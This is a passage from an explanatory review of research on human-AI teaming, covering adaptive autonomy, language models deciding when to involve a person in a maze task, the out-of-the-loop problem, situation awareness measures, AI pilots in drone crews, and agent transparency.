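| Agent's autonomy | Mean team score | Mean commands from the person | Rating for "the agent is intelligent" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Low | 197.4 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 19 | 2.6 |
| High | 210.9 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

The paper concludes that teams with the adaptive agent performed best. They had the highest average score, but none of the differences in team score was statistically significant. Their 9.1-point lead over teams with the high-autonomy agent could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of that difference would be about 9.4 points even if all 30 trials per agent counted as independent.

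The number of accepted deliveries did differ significantly, with teams that had the high-autonomy or adaptive agent accepting more than the other three groups. Because the agent with fixed high autonomy shared this advantage, the result isn't evidence that changing autonomy levels helps. The advantage probably came from the agent answering the door without being told to. Ratings of the agent's intelligence differed significantly only between the adaptive agent and the one with no autonomy.

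One reason for the similar scores is that people made up for the agents' shortcomings. They could do well with the least autonomous agent by commanding it step by step. The researchers had also designed the agent to sometimes misjudge which label the person needed. When it brought the wrong colour, people usually prepared a document to match or commanded it to bring another label. The researchers suggest that adapting might matter more in a task where mistakes have worse consequences.

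The experiment gives better evidence about how people respond to an agent's messages. The low-autonomy agent asked what to do 2,181 times, and people responded to only 27% of its messages. Many missed them because they were concentrating on their own part of the task, and replying meant moving a hand from the keyboard to the mouse. People accepted 66% of the moderate agent's suggestions and 42% of the adaptive agent's. They particularly disliked suggestions to change what they were doing, although participants with the more autonomous agents also wanted those agents to anticipate and plan more. An agent that constantly asks for instructions therefore gives the person less control than it seems to, because many of its questions go unanswered.

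The agent adjusted its own autonomy, but the person could give it a command at any time. The more autonomous versions could suggest an alternative once, then followed the original command unless the person agreed to the change. The software started most of the transfers of control, and the person could reverse them.

### When people switch for themselves

In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied adaptable control using a form of chess in which two partners share control of every move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides how to move it. Before each turn, participants chose one role and left the other to an AI that plays like an intermediate club player. Eight members of a chess club, ranging from novices to advanced players, each played a full game. The researchers excluded opening moves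 and positions already clearly won or lost, leaving 381 choices of role.

Participants chose the two roles almost equally often (192 times as hand and 189 as brain) and switched roles on 133 turns, about 35% of the total. In interviews, they said they often chose to be the hand when there were many options or they didn't know what to do, because the AI's choice of piece narrowed the options. They preferred to be the brain when a valuable piece was in danger or they feared a blunder. Before playing, participants had said which role they would want with weaker, equal and stronger partners, but only three of the eight then played as they had said.

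People switched in somewhat more *fragile* positions, where the game was more likely to turn. Fragility, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.052 before a switch and 0.044 otherwise. The moves after a switch were worse, losing an average of 0.43 pawns by a strong chess program's evaluation, compared with 0.33 without a switch. This doesn't show that switching made people play worse, because good moves are also harder to find in the positions where they switched. The analysis also treats the turns as separate observations, although they came from only eight people.

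Nargund and colleagues suggest that choosing a role each turn was tiring because participants had to evaluate the position and imagine how the move would go in each role. They say that participants rarely switched, though switching on a third of the turns doesn't seem rare. Still, a bus analyst who had to make a similar choice before every step would probably soon stop giving it much thought.

To reduce this burden, a system might predict when someone wants to switch roles and offer the switch then. The researchers trained a model on participants' eye movements, facial expressions and positions on the board, and it was right 64.7% of the time. A rule that always predicted "no switch" would have been right on about 65% of the turns, though it would never detect a switch. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested their model at each second of a turn rather than once per turn. Still,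 the model's accuracy is far too low for software to change the roles by itself.

People may also keep the division of control they start with. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* describes a field study by Alan and colleagues in which participants could set how much software did for them when they switched household electricity tariffs. Half raised the level to semi-autonomous, the others kept the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) examined interfaces in which people could operate an application themselves or hand tasks to an assistant. One group was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, but on average its members delegated only modestly more than people without such instructions, and some hardly delegated at all. That group still needed the fewest clicks and page changes, because a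 single successful request could replace a series of steps. Its members could thus have benefited considerably from a few well-chosen handovers, without switching constantly.

In *Working Easier or Working Harder?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Zhang (2026) tested whether overloaded people want an AI to take over. The 27 participants played a cooperative cooking game with two modes, one in which the player gave the instructions and one in which the AI did. When the players' pupils indicated the lowest mental load, 56% of their clicks on a switch button favoured the AI-led mode, compared with 19% at the highest load. This suggests that people under strain hold on to control, although designers of adaptive systems often assume they want to hand it over.

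The evidence is weak, however. Zhang analysed 79,600 moments of play as if they were independent, but 97% of the variation in measured load was between people rather than within one person over time. So the result may only mean that the few players with high readings happened to like giving orders. Average scores in the two modes differed by about eight points, which wasn't statistically significant, but the difference for individual players ranged from −55 to +85. If those differences reflect more than luck, who leads may matter a great deal to some people even though it has little effect on average.

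### A maze in which the model allocates control

Language models can now decide when to involve a person, and *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it. The paper starts from the premise that the amount of human involvement is a poor guide to the quality of a collaboration. An agent may leave a person out because it can do the work better, or because it has failed to notice that the person could help. It may involve a person often because the person is well placed to help, or because it can't do the task itself.

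To tell these cases apart, the researchers built a small maze, five cells by five, with exactly one route between any two cells. The model and a person each had an avatar, a figure that they moved through the maze. They shared one target and had to get either avatar there in as few turns as possible, with a limit of ten. Only one avatar moved each turn, and the model decided which. It could:

- move its own avatar one cell;
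- give the turn to the person and recommend a direction, which the person could ignore;
- give the turn to the person without a recommendation.

The model was given both avatars' positions and the whole maze as a written list of connections between cells, while the person saw only a small area around their own avatar. The prompt called the person a "teammate" and didn't specify who was closer to the target, so the model had to work that out. In a third of the games, the model's avatar started five moves from the target and the person's started seven moves away. In another third, both started five moves away. In the rest, the person's avatar was five moves away and the model's was seven, so sending the person could save two turns.

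The researchers tested four models: GPT 5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba, and Command A+ and the older Command R from Cohere. Each model first navigated 50 mazes alone. Four people then played 120 games each, making 480 games, or 40 for each combination of model and starting position. The main measure was the model's first decision in each game.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Person involved first, model closer | Person involved first, equal routes | Person involved first, person closer |
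|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models nearly always moved their own avatar unless the person had the shorter route, in which case they usually involved the person. Command R was not selective in this way. It involved the person most often when the routes were equal, and over whole games it gave the person roughly 60% to 65% of the turns whichever avatar was closer.

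These figures support the argument that counting involvement alone can mislead. Averaged over the three starting positions, Command R, the weakest model, gave the person about 64% of the turns, while each of the strong models gave the person a third or less. By that measure Command R would look the most collaborative, but it reached the target in only 18% of the games in which it was closer, 23% of those with equal routes and 45% of those in which the person was closer. The directions it proposed, for itself or for the person, were right less than half the time.

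The strong models' mistakes added few turns. Qwen 3.8 27B used the first turn on its own avatar in 17.5% of the games in which the person was closer. One wasted turn in each of those games would raise the average length from 5 turns to 5.175, and the actual average was 5.18. The model therefore seems to have corrected its mistake on the next turn and sent the person from then on. The same error rate would matter much more in a task where the first step is hard to undo.

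No model gave up its first move without recommending a direction, and models rarely did so later in the game, at 3% of turns or fewer. The design explains this more simply than reluctance to give up control would. The model had the full map and the person didn't, so a good recommendation could only help. The test would be more revealing if the person knew something the model didn't, as the analyst does after she has spoken to a depot. An agent that still attached a recommendation to every decision it passed to her might steer her away from the better answer.

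The experiment has other serious limits. All four players wrote the paper, so they knew what it was testing. With so few players and only ten maze layouts, the estimates are imprecise. The 82.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol, for example, has a 95% interval from 60% to 100%. The researchers describe the link between ability and selectivity only as an association. Command R was released in 2024 and the other three models in 2026, so it may differ from them in many ways besides its skill at mazes.

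### Whether such a team is human-led

The maze team wasn't human-led. People set its goal, and the player could ignore a recommended direction, but the game had no human override. The player couldn't claim a turn, refuse one or stop the model from moving its own avatar. The model started every transfer of control to the player.

The other two designs come closer. In the simulated office, the agent chose how much initiative to take, but the person's commands took priority. In the chess study, the person chose the roles on every turn but had to leave part of each move to the AI. A person who allocates control may therefore have no option that gives her full control of the result.

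Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 empirical studies and expect that agents could increasingly take on leadership or coordination roles as they improve. The maze results give this some support, since three of the models usually sent the right avatar. But those results cover only how well the models chose, and a model that chooses well may still lack the authority to assign tasks. Li and colleagues warn against using their findings to reduce human oversight in consequential settings.

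Adding a button that lets the player claim or refuse a turn would be an easy way to make the maze human-led. It is unclear whether this would help the team, because the researchers didn't measure how well the players navigated alone. Games with GPT 5.6 Sol were already close to the shortest possible length, so an override could hardly improve the score and might worsen it. Games with Command R had much more room for improvement, but a player with only a local view might not have known when to step in.

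If the button also required the player to approve each turn, the player would face the same tiring choices as in the chess study. The bus analyst could avoid most of them by setting rules beforehand, which should include a rule for tasks that the analyst and the AI could do equally well. When the routes in the maze were equal, the three strong models took the first move in at least 97.5% of games. That does no harm in a maze, but in an office the analyst may want some of these tasks, if only to stay familiar with the work.

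## How people lose track of the situation when an AI does the work

The less of a job the analyst does herself, the less she knows about it when something goes wrong. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it builds up in small steps. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent takes over the ridership estimates, which she made by hand last year.

1. At noon the agent starts on the estimates, and she starts phoning depots.
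2. She now sees much less of the data. Last year she read hundreds of rows an hour, but this year she glances at a progress bar between calls.
3. Her picture of the work gets older. At two o'clock she still believes that the estimates cover all twelve routes. That was true at noon, but the agent has since dropped the records of two.
4. At three the agent stops with an error message.
5. Before she can repair anything, she has to find out which records the agent used, what it changed and why.

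She hasn't been careless. Phoning the depots is a good use of her afternoon, and reading rows that the agent handles correctly would mostly waste it. Whether the failure does any harm depends on time. If she needs *n* minutes to notice it, *r* to rebuild her picture and *f* to fix the problem, and the harm starts after *d* minutes, she can prevent it only when

*n* + *r* + *f* < *d*.

Handing the estimates to the agent lengthens both *n* and *r*. She can absorb an extra hour's delay on Wednesday, but not on Friday, ten minutes before the council meets. If the agent produces totals that are too low without showing an error message, *n* could be several days.

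People can also lose track of what the automation is doing. In a presentation on aircraft automation, Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg, where the crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of about 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is just under 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as the crew expected.

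### Bainbridge's paradox

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, describes a paradox. Designers automate a process and keep a person to take over when the automation fails, but only someone who has been controlling the process is ready to do so.

She argues that operators work from conclusions, such as predictions they have already made and decisions that will affect what they do next, rather than from raw readings. These conclusions take time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant at once doesn't have that time. The plant is also likely to be in an unusual state, because otherwise nobody would need to take over.

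Bainbridge thought it impossible for operators to keep a close watch on automation. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Keeping a log doesn't ensure that operators pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also compensate for a fault, so that operators don't see it until it is too large to control. And a person may be unable to check a computer's decisions in real time, because the computer works faster and uses more information than a person can.

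Some of her remedies limit the automation. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, she argued, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when that is less efficient. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, which would also help preserve their skills. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

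Close checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checked the computer as well.

The National Academies report describes a related problem, which Endsley calls the *automation conundrum*. The more functions automation covers and the more reliable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. This is partly because organisations often automate a task so that people can do something else, such as the analyst's phone calls, and a clearer display doesn't help her until she looks at it.

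### A navigation task in which the software fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules modelled on human expertise. The experiment compared several levels of control, from people deciding without the system to full automation. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

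People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Awareness was worse at higher levels of automation, and people who kept some control over decisions did better than those under full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the alternatives, but they can accept a route they are given without working out why it is better.

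Two facts about the experiment support this explanation. Participants had no task besides navigation, so other work wasn't distracting them. Their workload ratings also showed no consistent relationship with the level of automation, so overload is an unlikely cause. If the explanation is right, the analyst could lose track of the estimates even while watching the agent make them all afternoon. But the experiment didn't rule out every cause other than passive processing, and the researchers word their conclusion cautiously.

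The National Academies committee says that intermediate levels of automation improve people's awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Measuring what a person knows

Researchers have three common ways to measure situation awareness, and they can give different answers about the same person.

In the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the task at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions about the situation that cover all three of Endsley's levels. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was true at that moment. If someone froze the bus project on Wednesday afternoon and closed the analyst's laptop, the results might look like this.

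| Level | Question | Her answer | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which month is the agent working on? | March | March | 1 |
| Perception | How many records has it dropped? | About 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Understanding | Does its model allow for the strike? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Understanding | What do the dropped records have in common? | Nothing | They come from the two newest routes | 0 |
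| Foresight | What will Friday's draft get wrong? | Nothing | It will understate ridership on those routes | 0 |
| Foresight | When will the run finish? | By four o'clock | At seven o'clock | 0 |

She scores 2 out of 2 for perception, 1 out of 2 for understanding and 0 out of 2 for foresight, which makes 3 out of 6. The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show that she has seen the relevant facts but hasn't worked out what they mean, so showing her the number of dropped records again wouldn't help. A single freeze gives a very rough score, so an experimenter would normally use several.

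SAGAT requires pausing the task, which is easy in a simulator and difficult in a working control room. It also depends on memory, so an analyst who has forgotten the number of dropped records but knows where to find it would lose a point.

The *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. The experimenter checks that the person is ready for a question, then asks it and times the answer. If the analyst takes 4 seconds to say which routes have lost records, she either knew or knew where to look. If she takes 40, she probably had to search. SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find information, which matters in real work. But a question can draw attention to something the person had missed, and answering it adds to the workload.

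The *Situation Awareness Rating Technique* (SART) asks people to rate themselves afterwards. In its short form they rate the demands of the situation (*D*), the attention they had available for it (*S*, for supply) and their understanding of it (*U*), each from 1 to 7. The score is

*U* − (*D* − *S*).

Suppose the analyst rates her understanding 6, the demands 2 and her available attention 3, which gives 6 − (2 − 3) = 7. A colleague who makes the estimates by hand finds the work hard and rates her understanding 5, the demands 6 and her attention 6, which gives 5 − (6 − 6) = 5. The analyst rates herself higher even though she has missed the problem with the newest routes, which her colleague might have found.

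Her score is high for two reasons. She can't lower her rating for a problem she doesn't know about, much as the people in the image experiment by Fügener and colleagues couldn't tell which hard images they were getting wrong. The formula also subtracts demand, and automation usually makes the work easier, which raises her score even if she understands no more.

The title of Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, suggests that tests and self-ratings of situation awareness can give different results. They sometimes agree. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, scores on both SAGAT, a test, and SART, a questionnaire, were higher when people received warnings of enemy obstacles by sound alone. But agreement in one task is weak evidence that a questionnaire can replace a test in another, particularly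 if the automation has made people comfortable.

### Better routine work and worse recovery

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage of the work, or if it also took over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of +1 would mean that every increase in automation went with a better result, and −1 that every increase went with a worse one. (For workload, a negative value means that people reported less of it.)

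| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but made recovery worse. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The result for situation awareness was significant but varied across experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five, didn't change in four and improved in two.

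The trade-off between routine performance and recovery looked much stronger when automation chose what to do instead of only helping people understand the situation. In six experiments that compared the two kinds of automation, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The −0.90 is much less secure than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and members of the same research team ran both. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember words better after producing them than after only reading them. They recommend keeping people involved in decisions and actions wherever recovery by hand is a serious concern.

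Because of the trade-off, the best level of automation depends on how often failures happen. If letting the agent choose its own statistical method saves the analyst *b* hours per run, fails in a share *p* of runs and adds *c* hours to each recovery, it saves time overall when

*b* > *pc*.

If the agent saves half an hour per run and each failure adds five hours, the arrangement saves time overall when fewer than one run in ten fails. A better agent lowers the failure rate, *p*. But the analyst will then check its work less often, which raises the time added per failure, *c*, so the expected time lost to failures falls more slowly than the failure rate and could rise.

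This calculation assumes that the laboratory results carry over to real work. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Real operators have years of training, written procedures, alarms and colleagues who may notice what they miss. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off in a realistic simulation of plant control and didn't find it. In a response to David Kaber, who studies levels of automation, they agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

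Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the plant study wasn't a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when automation works reliably for some time and then breaks down, leaving people to do its task by hand. A study without such a breakdown might show that more automation makes little difference in normal work, but it can't show that people recover just as well when the automation fails. If the trade-off appears only after a sudden and complete breakdown, though, designers of plants where automation rarely fails that way have less reason to give up its benefits. The laboratory finding is good evidence about novices facing a breakdown, but the question is still open for experienced crews, and the plant result is a reason not to assume that the same numbers apply to them.

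### Watching without expecting to act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable system that drove the car behind another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid.

The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, of the 76 drivers for whom the paper gives this result, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

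Those drivers perceived the obstacle, so they had the first level of situation awareness, but they apparently mispredicted what the car would do. Expecting it to brake or steer was a reasonable mistake after half an hour of faultless driving. If a safety system checked only where they were looking or whether their hands were on the wheel, they would have passed. An office could miss a similar mistake if it counts an analyst as supervising an agent just because she has the log open.

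Other driving studies suggest that supervision delays people's responses even without a crash. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers supervising hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers responded to hazards proactively when driving manually. It's less clear whether automation generally makes drivers look away from the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Drivers in the test-track study crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, so that result holds either way.

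### Non-pilots flying with an AI pilot

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues used a flight simulator to study how an AI's behaviour affects people's awareness of the situation when they can't easily do the AI's job. The researchers analysed data from 27 people who surveyed enemy ships from a mock aircraft cabin while an AI pilot flew. Twenty-two of the participants had no flight experience.

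The AI pilot behaved in one of four ways:

- It flew a search pattern, and the person could redirect it at any time.
- It flew the pattern and took requests, but could refuse them without explanation (the paper calls this "collaborative").
- It also steered around the ships' weapons, while the person could still choose where to go.
- When asked, it suggested a better search pattern, which the person could accept, reject or send back for another attempt.

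Each participant flew twice with each of the four behaviours, once under a light load of 10 slow ships and once under a heavy load of 20 faster ones, making 216 flights in total. After each flight, the participant answered one question about it, such as which part of the area had contained the most ships. Participants answered 79% of these questions correctly after light loads and 61% after heavy ones.

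Under heavy load, awareness was highest with the AI that suggested search patterns. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people have to think about the situation to judge a suggestion. Under light load, awareness was highest with the AI that refused requests, which also frustrated people most. Agbeyibor and colleagues say their results support their prediction that sharing authority without transparency would reduce awareness, but the result under light load is evidence against it. Perhaps people paid more attention to an aircraft that might not go where they asked. If so, frustration and awareness can rise together, and making an AI more pleasant to work with won't necessarily keep its user informed.

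One pass-or-fail question per flight is a rough measure of awareness. Each combination of behaviour and load has only 27 answers, so a typical score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Some of the drop from 79% to 61% under the heavier load may be due to harder questions, because counting 20 moving ships is harder than counting 10. The researchers found no significant relationship between awareness and the length of the mission or the damage to the aircraft. The AI pilot never failed during the experiment, so the experiment couldn't test whether people with better awareness would have recovered better from a failure.

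### People supervising language-model agents

None of these experiments measured the awareness of people supervising an agent built on a language model. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which a person monitors AI agents doing the tasks, but it offers arguments and no measurements. The closest evidence so far concerns attention. People in the simulated office left most of one agent's messages unanswered, and the software reviewers studied by He and colleagues approved more changes without comment as the amount of AI-written code grew. Neither finding shows what those people understood about the work, since a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have understood it perfectly.

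Some of the older results probably apply to AI agents better than others. The half-hour limit on vigilance applies to displays where little happens, whereas an agent's log may contain far more than anyone can read. Bainbridge's point about computers that decide faster than people can check seems more relevant. An agent also leaves a written record, which could help people work out what is happening faster than they could in a plant or a moving car, provided the record is accurate and short enough to read. But in most of the laboratory studies of recovery, the automation broke down completely, so people soon knew they had to take over. A language model's mistake can look just like finished work, in which case noticing the mistake is the slow part of recovery.

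An office could measure the effect with a small experiment. It would give the same analysis to three groups, one making the estimates by hand, one approving each of the agent's steps, and one receiving only the result. At random moments it would pause the work, hide the log and ask questions like those in the SAGAT example. It would then plant an error, such as the missing records from the two newest routes, and time how long each group took to notice it and how long to repair it. If the group approving each step did no better than the group receiving only the result, the approvals would be taking up time without helping people keep track of the work.

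## How human and AI teammates keep each other informed

A person can follow her own part of the work closely and still not pass on information a teammate needs. On Tuesday a depot manager gives the analyst the dates of the drivers' strike, and the analyst writes them in her notebook. The agent needs those dates to estimate how much of the March dip the strike caused, but it can't read the notebook.

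Endsley defines *team situation awareness* as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. *Shared situation awareness* covers only what more than one member needs to know, and is the degree to which those members have the same awareness of it. The National Academies committee uses both definitions for human-AI teams. On Tuesday morning, the bus team's needs might look like this.

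| Fact | Analyst needs it | Agent needs it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the strike | Yes | Yes | Analyst |
| Week in which ridership fell | Yes | Yes | Agent |
| Which depot manager avoids her calls | Yes | No | Analyst |
| Which data field holds the stop number | No | Yes | Agent |

The last two rows are fine as they are. The first two are shared needs, and each requires one message. Agreement isn't enough, though, because both parties can be wrong about the same thing, such as believing that the strike lasted four days when it lasted five.

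The committee expects many mismatches in human-AI teams, because people and AI systems take in different information and interpret it with different mental models. It wants each party to keep track of the task, its teammate and its own limits. In 2022 it listed how much shared awareness such teams need as an open research question.

### Awareness as knowledge or as interaction

Endsley defines awareness in terms of what the members know, while Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and a colleague treat it as something the members do together. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* (2017), a reprint of a 2006 article, they ask whether every member must independently be aware of a critical change for the team to be aware of it. They propose a measure based on how the team coordinates when something changes.

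The same team can be judged differently under the two views. Suppose an office's ticket server fails. Everyone there could answer questions about the failure correctly, but nobody calls the technician because each person assumes someone else has. That team scores well on knowledge and badly on interaction. Another office might fix the server quickly even though no one there understands the whole problem. Coordination scores also have a weakness, because a team can succeed through luck or technical skill rather than coordination.

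In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) try to combine the two kinds of theory. They contrast Endsley's account with a theory by Stanton and colleagues, which, like Cooke and Gorman's, treats awareness as a property of the whole system. In Stanton's theory, team members need compatible pictures of the situation rather than identical ones, and they pass on only what a teammate can use.

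The ATSA model gives the person and the AI a cycle each, the loop of mental model, action and world described earlier. A third cycle describes the team, with *teaming understanding* in place of the mental model and *teaming control* in place of individual action. What the members exchange, the *transactive part*, connects the individual cycles to the team's. The strike dates would move through the model as follows:

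1. The analyst learns the dates, which changes only her own mental model.
2. She enters them in the project log in a form that the agent can use. This is the transactive part.
3. The strike now belongs to the teaming understanding, so the team can plan around it.
4. The agent reruns its model while she checks the dates with a second depot. This is teaming control.
5. The new estimate and the second depot's answer update both parties' mental models.

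This makes the model useful for finding where information stopped, which in the notebook example was between the first and second steps. But the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the model. It also claims that team performance won't suffer as long as understanding and control are maintained, which is hard to test unless someone measures both separately from performance.

### Drone crews with an AI pilot

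Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Cooke studied these exchanges in a simulation of a remotely piloted aircraft. Three crew members, connected by text chat, had to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator sent the pilot information about the next target, the pilot and the photographer negotiated altitude and airspeed, and the photographer told the others whether the picture was good. Any late message could make the crew waste time over the target or miss a photograph.

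The researchers scored each crew's overall performance and its efficiency at the targets. For efficiency, a crew started with 1,000 points and lost one for each second spent within range of a target and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. To measure team awareness, the researchers introduced unexpected problems, called "roadblocks", and recorded whether the crew overcame them. They also counted how often members *pushed* information (sent it before anyone asked) and *pulled* it (asked for it).

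In the first experiment in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke told some navigators and photographers that their pilot was a synthetic agent and others that the pilot was a person elsewhere. A human participant flew the aircraft in both cases. Crews who believed they had an AI pilot liked the pilot more, reported less workload and offered it more suggestions, but they planned less and were less efficient at the targets. As in the interviews by Musick and colleagues, people's beliefs about their teammate changed how they worked with it.

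The second experiment used a real AI pilot, built on a computer model of human thinking. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compares three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind, that differed only in their pilot.

| | AI pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Level with novice | Level with AI | Best |
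| Efficiency at targets | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Roadblocks overcome | Level with novice | Level with AI | Most |
| Main way of getting information | Pulling | Pushing | Pushing |
| Pattern of messages over time | Rigid | Unstable | In between |

Gao and colleagues' chapter on human-led collaboration summarises this research as showing that human-AI teams can match non-expert human teams but not expert ones. However, each "expert" crew had only one expert, a trained researcher who acted as pilot. The result therefore shows how much one good coordinator can help two ordinary teammates, which fits Cooke and Gorman's view better than a comparison of three experts with three novices would have. The human-AI teams scored lower on coordinated awareness only when compared with crews that had an expert pilot, which qualifies the statement in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*,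 a scoping review, that human-AI teams score significantly lower.

Among the all-human crews, those that pushed more information tended to perform better. This relationship was weaker in crews with the AI pilot. The researchers attribute this to the AI pilot, which could identify the information it needed but didn't anticipate what the navigator and photographer needed in time, so they had to ask. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign crews to push more or less information, so crew skill may explain both the pushing and the better performance.

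A third experiment followed crews over ten 40-minute missions, with a trained researcher imitating the AI pilot. Pushing increased from mission to mission, pulling decreased and performance improved, although ordinary practice could explain all three. As the missions went on, the crews overcame more failures in their displays but fewer failures by the pilot. They dealt poorly with a cyber-attack in the last mission. Working with the same agent for longer apparently didn't make crews better at handling its mistakes.

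*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), the final report on the AI pilot project, covers work from 2011 to 2016. Language models have since made it much easier for software to understand and write messages. The problem the researchers identified remains, because an agent with perfect English can still fail to recognise that the photographer needs the altitude now.

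### What the agent should report

In 2014 Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what an agent should reveal about itself, with three levels based on Endsley's. The agent shows its goals and actions at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and what the person should expect to happen at the third. On Wednesday, the bus agent could send one message at each level.

| Level | What it covers | Message to the analyst |
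|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing | "Estimating March ridership on all twelve routes. 300 records dropped." |
| 2 | Why | "The dropped records have no stop number, which the model needs to assign riders to routes. All come from the two newest routes." |
| 3 | What it expects | "Totals for the two newest routes will probably be too low. The run should finish at seven o'clock." |

In the earlier SAGAT example, the messages at levels 2 and 3 would have supplied exactly what the analyst was missing.

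Chen and colleagues extended the model in 2018 so that information flows both ways. The analyst would tell the agent that she is phoning the depots because the ticket data can't explain the dip, and that she expects to have the strike dates by four o'clock. The agent could then postpone the estimate that depends on them.

Gao and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why transparency helps. They think it helps by activating a mental model the teammates share. The level 2 message, for example, is useless to an analyst who doesn't know how the software assigns riders to routes. Gao and colleagues also cite other researchers who argue that a successful team needs more than transparency.

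Messages also take up attention. In the simulated office described earlier, people left most of one agent's questions unanswered. If the bus agent sent all three levels for every record it dropped, the analyst would soon stop reading. It could instead send level 1 to the log and interrupt her only when a level 3 forecast affects a decision she has to make. But then she depends on the agent to detect its own problems, and a wrong forecast could reassure her when she should be checking.

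### Learning about the agent beforehand

An office can also explain the agent before the work starts, when people have more time to read. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested two ways to do this with 60 people, nearly all experienced video game players. Each participant flew one simulated aircraft while a rule-based AI flew another. In four rounds of four minutes, they had to identify targets and the weapons of hostile ones. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the AI's aircraft could take more damage.

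Twenty participants first read a six-page document about how the AI made decisions and what it did well and badly. The document was modelled on the *model cards* that developers publish with machine-learning models. Another 20 had a practice round with the AI. The remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands, and practised without it.

| | Document | Practice with the AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
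| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz on the AI's behaviour, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

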